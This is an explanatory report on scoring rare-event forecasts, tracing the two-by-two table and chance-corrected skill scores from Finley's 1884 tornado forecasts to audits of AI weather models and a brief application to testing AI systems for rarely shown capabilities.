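# Thresholds and chance correction in scoring rare events, with applications to AI evaluation

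## Lay out the results: the two-by-two table and why accuracy misleads

Forecast verification measures how well forecasts match what happened. Weather services developed most of its methods, but the same arithmetic applies wherever yes-or-no judgments can later be checked, as in medical diagnosis. Verification is hardest when events are rare, because a forecaster can earn a very high score by always predicting that nothing will happen, and a forecaster with real skill can score lower. For rare events, apparent skill depends heavily on where the scorer draws the line between event and non-event, and on how much the scorer subtracts for success expected by chance.

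The argument over these choices goes back to one set of forecasts. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried to predict tornadoes in 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day he studied the weather map and marked each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. When checking the results, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during that period. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the episode, pools the three months of results into a single table.

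| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits (a) | 72 false alarms (b) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses (c) | 2,680 correct negatives (d) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 (n) |

The two-by-two table, also known as a contingency table or confusion matrix, counts the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no forecast. A hit is an event that the forecaster predicted and that happened. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen, a miss is an event that happened but that nobody predicted, and a correct negative is a case where the forecaster predicted no event and none happened. Every score for yes-or-no forecasts in the following sections is calculated from these four counts.

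Finley reported his accuracy, the share of his forecasts that were correct, which was (a + d)/n = 2,708/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, for an accuracy of 98.2%. A letter in *Science* that August, signed only "G.", had already made the same point, with "an ignoramus in tornado studies" as the rival forecaster. The problem is now called the accuracy paradox, though Ebert and Milne (2022) remark in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that the name is much newer than the observation.

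Finley is right a + d times and the constant forecaster b + d times. The 2,680 correct negatives (d) count equally for both, so the difference is a − b, hits minus false alarms. Finley could therefore beat the constant forecast on accuracy only if more than half of his tornado forecasts came true. They did in one part of his data, the eight-hour forecasts for May, where eight of his ten tornado forecasts came true and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for always forecasting "no tornado". In March, 37 of his 43 tornado forecasts failed, and his accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 98.3% for the constant forecast.

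Accuracy is also unreliable for comparing forecasts of different events. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, illustrates its verification guide with an invented year of daily rain forecasts: 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. Their accuracy is 83%, far below Finley's 96.6%. But the rain forecasts beat a constant forecast of "no rain", which would have scored only 71% that year, while Finley's did not beat a constant forecast of "no tornado".

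Finley's critics disagreed about what he had done wrong. Gilbert thought the mistake was treating forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, argued in 1888 that the mistake was averaging the success rates of two unlike kinds of forecast at all. Wladimir Köppen, writing in 1893, kept the two kinds separate. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. These rates make it hard to maintain that he knew nothing, and "favourable for tornadoes" seems a fair description of a district where the chance was about thirty times higher than elsewhere.

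### The rates, and two that people confuse

Each of the following rates divides one part of the table by another. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) shows that three of them (frequency bias, hit rate and false-alarm rate) and the total number of forecasts are enough to reconstruct all four cells. Any single score leaves out some of the information in the table.

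| Quantity | Formula | Finley's value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a + c)/n | 51/2,803 = 1.8% |
| Hit rate (H) | a/(a + c) | 28/51 = 54.9% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | b/(b + d) | 72/2,752 = 2.6% |
| Share of alarms that were false | b/(a + b) | 72/100 = 72% |
| Frequency bias | (a + b)/(a + c) | 100/51 = 1.96 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurred. It depends on the world and on how the scorer defines the event, and the forecaster has no influence on it. Ebert and Milne use the conventional upper limit of 5% for rare events, and the base rate for Finley's tornadoes is well below that.

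The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. Finley predicted slightly more than half. Weather services call the hit rate the probability of detection. *POD, FAR, and CSI*, a glossary entry, also lists the names recall (in machine learning) and sensitivity or true positive rate (in medicine). Some writers use "hit rate" to mean accuracy, as Ebert and Milne note, so when a hit rate of 97% is reported for a rare event, it is worth checking whether the figure is actually accuracy.

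Frequency bias is the number of alarms divided by the number of events. A value of 1 means that the forecaster predicted the event as often as it happened, though not necessarily on the right occasions. Finley predicted nearly twice as many tornadoes as people reported. Some of the excess may be due to unreported tornadoes. Finley thought that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and Stephenson considers this the most likely explanation. If so, some of the 72 false alarms were for real tornadoes that nobody recorded, although the same gaps in the network would also have hidden misses among the 2,680 correct negatives. Forecasters may also overpredict on purpose, because a missed tornado usually does more harm than a false alarm.

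People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that were false, which weather services call the "false alarm ratio". The false-alarm rate divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, giving 2.6%. The false alarm ratio divides the same 72 by the 100 alarms, giving 72%. Someone deciding whether to go down to the cellar after an alarm needs to know the false alarm ratio.

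The false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that are false can differ greatly, because only the second depends on the base rate. If s is the base rate, the share of alarms that are false is F(1 − s) / [F(1 − s) + Hs]. For a forecaster with Finley's hit rate and false-alarm rate, about 10% of alarms would be false if the event occurred in 30% of cases, and about 98% if it occurred once in a thousand cases. A small false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that an alarm is correct, and the evidence is weaker for rarer events.

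Specialists make this mistake too. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" for US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but that figure is the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms. They later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), with a survey of articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used either term, 10 used it inconsistently with the accepted definition. They advise researchers to state in every write-up how they calculated the figure. This seems right, and quoting the two counts (72 of 2,752, or 72 of 100) shows the calculation without any terminology.

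Skill is performance beyond that of a stated reference. Measured by accuracy, Finley has negative skill against the constant forecaster, who never predicts a tornado. But he has plenty of skill against someone who issues 100 tornado forecasts at random. Ebert and Milne calculate that he got more than 15 times as many tornadoes right as such a guesser could expect. The constant forecaster is still used as a reference. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), a study of a heatwave warning service, uses an imaginary service that never warns as a benchmark.

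### The event threshold and the decision threshold

Two thresholds produce a table like Finley's. The event threshold is the level a quantity must pass for the event to count as having happened. The decision threshold is the forecast probability above which somebody raises an alarm.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) illustrate event thresholds and probability thresholds with an imaginary service that warns Sydney of heavy rain over 24 hours. Its event thresholds are 100, 150 and 200 mm, and its probability thresholds are 10%, 40% and 70%. If a forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm, that passes the 40% threshold for that amount but not the 70% threshold. The forecaster will have lower probabilities for 150 mm and 200 mm, and the service sets its warning level from all three probabilities together.

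Moving the event threshold shifts cases between the columns of the table. Raising it from 100 to 200 mm means that fewer days count as events, so the base rate falls even though the weather is the same. Cases shift between the rows when the decision threshold moves. Lowering it produces more alarms, and so more hits and usually more false alarms, but doesn't change the base rate. In *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021) vary both thresholds using forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its weather model 50 times with slight variations. For each event threshold, such as 50 mm in a day (a base rate of about 1% in their worldwide sample), they count how many of the 50 runs exceed it and draw up a separate two-by-two table for each number of runs that might trigger an alarm. One forecasting system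 thus yields dozens of tables, and readers can't tell which one a hit rate came from unless both thresholds are reported.

A scorer can change the result considerably by redefining the event. A critic named Curtis checked Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and found that only 21% of the cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both were hits. When he also counted adjacent districts, the figure for the same forecasts rose to 40%.

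The right decision threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let A be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. If the event has probability p, the expected harm is pM without an alarm and (1 − p)A with one, so the alarm is worth raising when p exceeds A/(A + M). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which sets the threshold at 50%. This is why Finley needed more than half of his alarms to come true. A 50% threshold is a poor choice for tornadoes. Nichols, another writer in Murphy's history, observed in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction.

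Decision thresholds differ from person to person because costs do. The Met Office's guide to scoring seasonal forecasts, *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, describes a "trigger" probability for preparing against a warm spring or a cold winter, which different users would set differently. The term "decision threshold" is not used consistently. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses it as this report does, for the probability at which a user acts, and gives the example of a city's decision to cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks. The heatwave study uses it for the cut-off between one warning category and the next, which is an event threshold.

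### Three uses of the table

Later sections apply this table to forecasts of rare events, tests of AI systems and people's predictions about AI. What counts as the "event" and the "forecast" is different in each.

| Use | One case | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rare events | A district during a stated period | A tornado occurs there | A tornado warning |
| Testing an AI system for a capability it rarely shows | One system and one kind of task | The system can do the task at or above a stated success rate | The evaluator's verdict after a limited number of attempts |
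| Scoring predictions about AI | One question with a deadline | The development in question happens in time | The probability or date that a person gave |

Tornado warnings are still the standard example of rare-event forecasting. In July 2025 the US Department of Commerce's Office of Inspector General, which oversees the National Weather Service, reported that the service had met its target for the false alarm ratio in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently fallen short of its target for the probability of detection. A stricter threshold for issuing warnings tends to lower both the false alarm ratio and the probability of detection, so the two figures should be read together. The scorer also has to decide what counts as a tornado forecast. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* notes that in 2022 about 1,660 Canadian severe thunderstorm warnings, 43% of the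 total, mentioned a possible tornado. Counting all of those as tornado forecasts would greatly increase the number in the table's false-alarm cell.

For the AI test, suppose a system completes some dangerous task in one attempt out of 200. The evaluator counts any rate above one in 1,000 as having the capability, so the event has occurred. If the evaluator makes ten attempts and reports the capability if at least one succeeds, there is about a 95% chance that all ten will fail and the result will be a miss. The equivalent of Finley's constant forecaster is an evaluator who clears every system without testing any. If only 2% of systems have the capability, that evaluator will be right 98% of the time.

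In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included predictions about AI. The 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants also estimated the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To enter such an estimate in a two-by-two table, the scorer must define the event by choosing a deadline and deciding what counts as a gold medal for a machine. If a participant gave a 30% chance of gold by that deadline, the scorer also needs a decision threshold to put the answer in the "yes" or "no" row.

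## Define the event: absolute and relative thresholds

A scorer can set the event threshold at a fixed level, at a percentile of a reference population, or at the most extreme value in an archive (the record). This choice sometimes determines which forecaster scores best.

An absolute threshold defines the event by a fixed amount, such as 50 mm of rain in a day. The base rate then varies with place and season; Bergen, for example, gets 50 mm in a day far more often than Cairo. The number of forecast events can also differ from the number of observed ones, because a model that tends to forecast too little rain will predict 50 mm less often than it falls. Absolute thresholds suit people whose losses depend on the amount. For example, a town's storm drain overflows at a certain flow, however unusual that flow is for the town.

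A percentile threshold fixes how often events occur and lets the amount that counts as an event vary by place. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of past daily rainfall at each place, about 5% of days are events everywhere, even if the threshold in a desert is only a trace of drizzle. Percentile thresholds suit people who have adapted to local conditions. They also help when pooling places with different base rates or comparing an AI system with a range of human scores, as later sections explain.

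The scorer has to say which population the percentile comes from. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, used two populations. They pooled all of a region's data for 2020 and took the most extreme values, such as the top 5%, wherever in the region they occurred. They also set a separate threshold at each grid point, so that every place had its own extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, set a separate threshold for each place, month and hour, so an unusually warm January night can count as a heat extreme.

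A record threshold requires an event to beat every value in a given archive, so it fixes neither the amount nor the frequency. A longer archive makes records rarer. In an unchanging climate, the hottest moment of July 2018 at a given place would have a 1 in 40 chance of beating every July from 1979 to 2017. Because the climate is warming, heat records are more common than this and cold records are rarer. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records over land in 2020. Each record is for one grid cell at one time of day, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of them. Even so, only about 1 in 1,100 combinations of cell and time was a heat record.

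Record-breaking weather matters to people who prepare for the worst they remember. It is also a hard test for systems that learn from an archive, because it lies outside the range of their training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the records as they stood in 2017, when the training data for most of their AI models ended, even when later weather broke them.

### Matching percentiles

A scorer who uses a percentile threshold can calculate it from the observations and apply the same amount to the forecasts. A model that forecasts too little rain still loses points. Alternatively, the scorer can calculate separate thresholds for the forecasts and the observations, using the same percentile. This removes errors in amount and tests only whether the forecaster ranked the cases correctly.

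Suppose that five storms exceed 50 mm and that a model forecasts every storm, large or small, at 70% of its true size.

| | Storm 1 | Storm 2 | Storm 3 | Storm 4 | Storm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed peak (mm) | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 51 |
| Forecast peak (mm) | 56 | 49 | 42 | 38.5 | 35.7 |
| Hit, with 50 mm as the line for both | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hit, with each series cut at its own top five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

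With a threshold of 50 mm for both series, the hit rate is one in five. If the event is instead defined as the five largest values in each series, the hit rate is five in five. Both figures are correct, because the model identifies the five largest storms but its forecast amounts are too low to take literally.

The general rule is matched-percentile thresholding. Let F_o(x) be the share of observed values at or below x, and F_f(x) the same share for the forecasts. An observed threshold t then corresponds to the forecast threshold

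t_f = F_f⁻¹(F_o(t)).

The scorer finds the percentile of t among the observations and sets t_f to the value at the same percentile among the forecasts. In the example, t is 50 mm and t_f is 35 mm, and an alarm at every forecast above 35 mm would have caught all five storms. The formula assumes that values rarely tie. Rainfall data include many days of exactly zero, so the scorer needs a rule for ties if the threshold is low.

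Matching makes the number of forecast events equal the number of observed ones, so misses equal false alarms (b = c) and the frequency bias is 1. A model that forecast every storm at 7% of its true size would also score five out of five. The scorer should therefore print the frequency bias at the absolute threshold (0.2 here), or the pair of thresholds (50 and 35 mm), beside the matched score. It also matters when the scorer worked out t_f, because a forecaster can use a correction estimated from last year's storms but can't know this year's distribution of outcomes in advance.

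### The Fractions Skill Score

Some scores practically require matching. The Fractions Skill Score (FSS) is a popular score for rain maps, and its purpose is to soften the "double penalty": a storm forecast 10 km from where it fell counts once as a false alarm and once as a miss. For each grid square, the scorer takes the surrounding neighbourhood and works out the fraction of squares above the threshold, f in the forecast and x in the observations. Then

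FSS = 1 − Σ(f − x)² / Σ(f² + x²).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose rain never shares a neighbourhood with the observed rain scores 0.

Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How Neighbourhood Scores Reflect Forecast Error*, held everything else constant and worked out which ratio of forecast to observed frequency earns the highest FSS. An honest score would peak at a ratio of 1. Let r be the correlation between the forecast and observed fractions, let C be the standard deviation of the observed fractions divided by their mean, and suppose that the two sets of fractions vary equally. The best ratio is then

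√(1 + 2C² + C⁴r²) − C²r,

which exceeds 1 unless the correlation is perfect or C is close to zero, as it is for very large neighbourhoods. With C = 1 and r = 0.5 it is 1.30, so a forecaster gains by predicting the event 30% too often, though only from 0.75 to 0.77. With no correlation at all the best ratio is 1.73, and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.58. In these two cases, at least, the forecaster with less idea of where the rain will fall gains more from exaggerating.

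Antonio concludes that scorers should use the FSS only after removing the frequency bias, for instance by matching percentiles. Matching can fail at the edges of the map, where neighbourhoods extend past the data. Some frequency bias returns if the software fills the gap with zeros, but not if it mirrors the data at the edge. Events that either happen or don't, such as lightning strikes, may have no amount to take a percentile of. For these, Antonio recommends the Brier Divergence Skill Score, which divides the same squared differences by those of an independent reference forecast and peaks when the frequencies agree. Neither score fully removes the double penalty, and both can still reward a somewhat blurred forecast, even with matched percentiles.

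The usual pass mark for the FSS is also doubtful. Users tend to call a forecast useful when it scores above one half plus half the base rate. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, point out that the derivation of this mark puts one forecast in the numerator and a different one in the denominator, and that forecasts below it can have considerable skill. They replace it with the score of a forecast that scatters events at random with the right frequency. For a base rate p, a neighbourhood w squares wide and observed fractions with standard deviation s, that score is

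2p² / (2p² + p(1 − p)/w² + s²).

On single grid squares this reduces to p, so for an event with a 1% base rate, random scatter scores 0.01, while the traditional pass mark is 0.505. The random score rises as the neighbourhood widens, so a fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach by chance.

### How much of a gain is calibration?

Matched percentiles are an old remedy. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) uses them to audit published claims about deep-learning rain forecasts, mainly on SEVIR, a dataset of radar observations of storms. In each of its 1,872 test events, a system receives 13 radar frames and predicts the next 12. The highest threshold in common use is 219 on the dataset's intensity scale, and about one pixel in 1,238 reaches it.

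The usual scoring procedure divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and counts a block as an event if its brightest pixel reaches 219. The scorer then computes the critical success index, CSI = a/(a + b + c), which is the share of blocks with a forecast event, an observed event or both that were hits. Gilbert introduced this ratio in his 1884 reply to Finley. A system that predicts too few events gets a low CSI even if every event it predicts is in the right place.

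Many neural networks have this fault because they are trained to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might be in either of two places, that average is a broad, weak storm covering both. In one SEVIR event, the forecast followed the storm well, but only 16 of its blocks reached 219, compared with 94 in the observations.

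Munim and colleagues gave each system a "free knob", a map that raises or lowers its pixel values to fit the observed distribution. They fitted the map on half of the events and scored the system on the other half. The map needs no retraining and cannot reverse the order of any two pixels. If it removes part of the difference between two systems, that part is not evidence that one ranks locations better. When the scorer takes the brightest pixel of each block, applying the map amounts to matched-percentile thresholding.

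The table gives their results at 219. The CSI difference is that of the system named first, relative to the other.

| Comparison | Frequency bias of each | CSI difference, raw | CSI difference, both recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CasCast backbone against EarthFormer | 0.17 and 0.28 | −29.5% | +5.3% |
| CasCast cascade against its backbone | 1.04 and 0.17 | +109.1% | +12.9% |
| CasCast cascade against EarthFormer | 1.04 and 0.28 | +47.4% | +18.9% |
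| EarthFormer against persistence | 0.28 and 1.02 | +8.2% | +31.3% |

The top row compares two checkpoints, or saved sets of trained weights, of a single architecture called EarthFormer. One is the official release, and the developers of a system called CasCast trained the other. Because the architecture is the same, it cannot explain the raw gap of 29.5%, though most readers would take a gap that large for an advance in design. The two groups' training methods differed in more than the random seed, so the cause of the raw gap is unknown. After recalibration the gap changes sign, and it does so at five of the six standard thresholds.

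CasCast adds a second stage to its backbone, a diffusion model that restores sharp detail. The CasCast paper reported that this cascade raised CSI at 219 by 91.8% and presented the gain as evidence for cascaded modelling of regional extremes. Munim and colleagues measured a gain of 109.1% in their run, and their main control, which recalibrated both stages, removed 88% of that relative gain. Two less restrictive controls, one with a separate map for each threshold and block rule and one with the map fitted after the blocks were formed, removed 105% and 106% of it, which leaves the cascade slightly behind its backbone. In CSI points, the main control cut the gap from 0.160 to 0.034, or by 79%, so calibration accounts for most of the gain by either measure.

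If calibration is the cause, the map should hardly change the score of a system whose frequency bias is already near 1. Persistence, a forecast that repeats the last radar frame, shows storms with their real peaks. Its frequency bias stayed between 0.993 and 1.020, and the map changed its CSI by at most 0.8%. Image segmentation, in which a network labels the pixels belonging to each kind of object, provides a control from outside weather because its standard score, intersection over union, is the same ratio as CSI. Across 20 kinds of object, the average change in score was −0.002, and scores for rare kinds changed no more than scores for common ones. The paper had predicted that rarity would matter there and reports that the prediction failed. It concludes that the problem arises only when the threshold is fixed in advance and the system is badly calibrated at that threshold.

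Rarity does make the problem worse for systems trained on squared error. In a separate experiment with satellite images, a network was retrained at six thresholds. The map changed CSI by −2.3% when events filled 20% of the image and by +250.8% when they filled 0.26%. Most of that growth comes from the sharp fall in CSI itself, since the absolute change in CSI stayed below 0.03 at every threshold.

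They also compared every pair of six systems under 30 combinations of threshold and block rule. Of the 450 contrasts, 64 changed sign after recalibration, and in 46 of those the 95% intervals excluded zero both before and after. The contrasts changed most for pairs with the most unequal frequency biases (correlation 0.90). All 450 contrasts come from the same six systems, and many of the reversals involve small gaps, so the count is weak evidence of how often published rankings in general would flip.

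What remains after recalibration is neither a measure of pure placement skill nor a bound on it. For CasCast, the remainder is +12.9% under one control and −6.5% under another, so the score doesn't show whether the cascade places extremes better than its backbone. The audit covers a limited set of comparisons and only scores computed from a two-by-two table, and it doesn't produce a corrected ranking. A frequency bias of 1 gives a common basis for comparison but may be the wrong setting for a given user, as with tornado warnings. The paper acknowledges that getting the amplitude right at a physical threshold is real skill. CasCast's second stage is therefore a real improvement for someone who compares its raw output with a fixed limit, though it is weak evidence about where storms will go.

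### AI weather models at the 95th percentile and at the record

The same audit covered a current dispute in weather forecasting. FuXi is an AI model of the global atmosphere, and HRES is the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. At a threshold of 50 mm of rain in a day, three days ahead, FuXi forecast only 16% as many events as occurred. Its CSI was 0.025 below that of HRES before Munim and colleagues recalibrated both forecasts, and 0.082 above it afterward.

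At moderate thresholds, AI models already do well without such help. Olivetti and Messori compared HRES with two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using 702 forecasts per grid point from 2020. They measured error only on values beyond an extreme percentile, and the AI models could compete with HRES in most regions. The AI models did best on temperature extremes nearer the tropics and at shorter lead times, and results varied by region and type of event.

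Zhang and colleagues object that percentiles of this kind capture mostly moderate extremes, so they set the threshold at the previous record instead. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on data from 2020. Across all cases, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The AI models also forecast too few records. The two AI models with forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern in that year.

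An earlier case study found a similar pattern, though for only one event. The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021 broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 °C. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, found that HRES had smaller errors across the region than the AI models up to six and a half days ahead, whereas the AI models had smaller errors in the ordinary summer of 2022. But the AI models did substantially better than HRES on a North American winter storm earlier in 2021.

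Moving the threshold from the 95th percentile to the record seems to change which forecast scores best. Two replies in 2026 argue that much of the change comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi give something close to an average of the possible temperatures, which is milder than the hottest of them. HRES gives one possible course of the weather, which can be hotter than what actually happens. Scoring only the cases where a heat record fell favours forecasts that tend to be too hot, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma and discussed in a later section. Wessel and colleagues found the same advantage within a single physics-based system. In more than 80% of cases where a heat record fell, HRES was hotter than the mean of the centre's own 50-run ensemble, and for that reason its errors on records were much smaller.

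Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down and counted false alarms as well as misses, and HRES still did better. HRES also had smaller errors when both it and GraphCast forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome. Given these checks, the objection isn't enough to dismiss the finding, but the shifts were a fairly blunt correction, with one setting for the whole map.

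*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities at each grid point, assuming only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower expected outcome. It then scored them with more weight on the extremes. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold moved through 101 percentiles, from the lowest value in a 41-year archive to the highest. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time tested.

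The recalibration used the same 2020 data as the scoring, so it shows how useful each forecast could have been to a user with perfect knowledge of its past errors. Recalibrating Pangu-Weather and HRES on separate data largely preserved their order. A companion study on 2022, which Biegert and colleagues summarise, had less one-sided results. All models started from the same analysis of the weather, and HRES was still best on records at short lead times even after recalibration, losing its consistent lead only at longer ones. The AI models' errors there were mostly misses and those of HRES mostly false alarms, as one would expect if the models differ more in calibration than in how much information their forecasts contain.

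Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, two AI systems that issue many possible outcomes rather than a single value, with the centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. On the Brier score, a squared-error score for probabilities, WeatherNext2 improved on the ensemble three days ahead by 23% at the 90th percentile and by 24% for records. WeatherGen's advantage rose from 16% at the 90th percentile to 21% for records. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, lowered its figure to 9–16%. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than both AI systems, so for heat at least, calibration doesn't fully explain the AI systems' lead.

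On this evidence, anyone comparing GraphCast's single number with the old record should expect that number to be too low. This is a poor reason to think that AI systems in general are worse than physics-based models at forecasting heat records, and Wessel and colleagues' comparison suggests that the better AI systems are more skilful. The question is more open for wind and rain, which that study did not cover. AI models may still extrapolate badly, but in the one year studied, any such weakness did not make their probabilities worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

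Which events count as records also depends heavily on the dataset the scorer uses. Most of these studies take the record threshold from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. When Zhang and colleagues kept that threshold but took the 2020 weather from the analysis used to start HRES forecasts, the number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235, while heat records rose only slightly. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The two datasets agreed much more often when the threshold was the 90th percentile.

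The disagreement is large enough to change which forecasts score better. Against the HRES analysis, the AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble on records throughout. Against ERA5, the ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours but the worse one at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own history to set the threshold. The AI systems again did better, with WeatherNext2 ahead by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

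## Subtract what chance would have scored

Even after the scorer has defined the event and filled in the two-by-two table, some of the hits in it may be luck. Gilbert worked out how many in his 1884 reply to Finley. Suppose a forecaster scatters a + b alarms at random over n occasions, and the event happens on a + c of them. Each alarm has a probability of (a + c)/n of falling on an event, so the number of hits to expect by chance is

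a_r = (a + b)(a + c)/n.

For Finley, that is 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8 hits. He had 28, so by Gilbert's reasoning about 26.2 of them were due to skill. The same calculation for correct negatives gives (b + d)(c + d)/n, or 2,653.8, and Finley's 2,680 also exceed this by 26.2. The two surpluses are always equal, because both equal (ad − bc)/n. A forecaster therefore beats chance exactly when ad is greater than bc. A random guesser with 100 alarms would be right 2,655.6 times on average, compared with Finley's 2,708. The rarity of tornadoes therefore accounts for almost all of his 96.6% accuracy.

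Statisticians now know a_r as the expected count in a chi-squared test. They usually trace it to Francis Galton, who calculated it in 1892 for the fingerprints of 105 pairs of brothers. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) argues that Gilbert deserves some of the credit because he published the same formula eight years earlier.

### Which chance, and best relative to what?

A surplus of 26.2 hits means little without a scale. Most chance-corrected scores fit one general form:

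skill score = (score − chance score) / (best score − chance score).

A guesser scores 0, a perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who does worse than guessing scores below 0. The scorer still has to decide which guessing strategy to use as the baseline and what counts as the best score.

The choice of guesser can turn a high score into a negative one. With accuracy as the measure and 100% as the best possible, Finley scores 0.93 against someone who tosses a coin for every forecast, 0.36 against a guesser who issues 100 alarms at random, and −0.86 against the constant forecaster. The guesser with 100 alarms is the usual choice because it raises the alarm as often as Finley did, so any difference between them must come from when and where they raised it.

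The scorer also needs a base rate for the guesser, and Gilbert took his from the same three months as the forecasts. H. H. Clayton objected in 1889 that it should come from an earlier period. According to Murphy, Kuipers introduced an index in the Netherlands in 1954 that used historical frequencies. The choice of period could matter for rare events, since one season may have far more or fewer of them than usual.

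Ebert and Milne show how much a forecaster's score depends on the choice of "best score". Finley made 52.4 more correct forecasts than would be expected from a guesser with his totals. A perfect forecaster would have been right all 2,803 times. Subtracting the same 2,655.6 correct forecasts expected by chance leaves a surplus of 147.4, so Finley's score is 52.4/147.4, or 0.36. This is the Heidke score. But a perfect forecaster would have issued 51 alarms, not 100, and a guesser with 51 alarms would be expected to be right more often. Subtracting that larger number leaves the perfect forecaster a surplus of 100.1 and raises Finley's score to 0.52, which is the Peirce score.

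Criminologists who predict juvenile delinquency have used a score called relative improvement over chance, which defines the best possible result differently. It holds the number of alarms and the number of events fixed, so the best Finley could have done with his 100 alarms is 51 hits and 49 false alarms. He scores 0.53. The drawback is that a forecaster can get a perfect score by avoiding only one kind of error. Someone who predicted one tornado correctly, missed the other 50 and raised no false alarms would score 1.

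### Five scores for one record

Each of the following scores equals Finley's surplus of 26.2 hits divided by the number given for it in the table.

| Score | Formula | Divisor | Finley's value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | (a − a_r)/(a + b + c − a_r) | 121.2 | 0.22 | Equitable threat score |
| Heidke | 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 73.7 | 0.36 | Cohen's kappa for two categories |
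| Peirce | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 50.1 | 0.52 | Youden's J, true skill statistic, Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant |
| Clayton | a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) | 96.4 | 0.27 | Markedness |
| Phi | (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 69.5 | 0.38 | Matthews correlation coefficient |

Gilbert's score is the critical success index with the hits expected by chance subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. Its minimum is −1/3, according to MET's *Appendix C Verification Measures*, part of the manual for a software package that calculates such scores.

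The Heidke score is named after a German author who published it in 1926 to score forecasts of wind strength. Doolittle had derived it in 1888, but he wrote that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value", because a correction for chance did not resolve his objection to Finley's averaging. Outside meteorology, the same formula is best known as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders.

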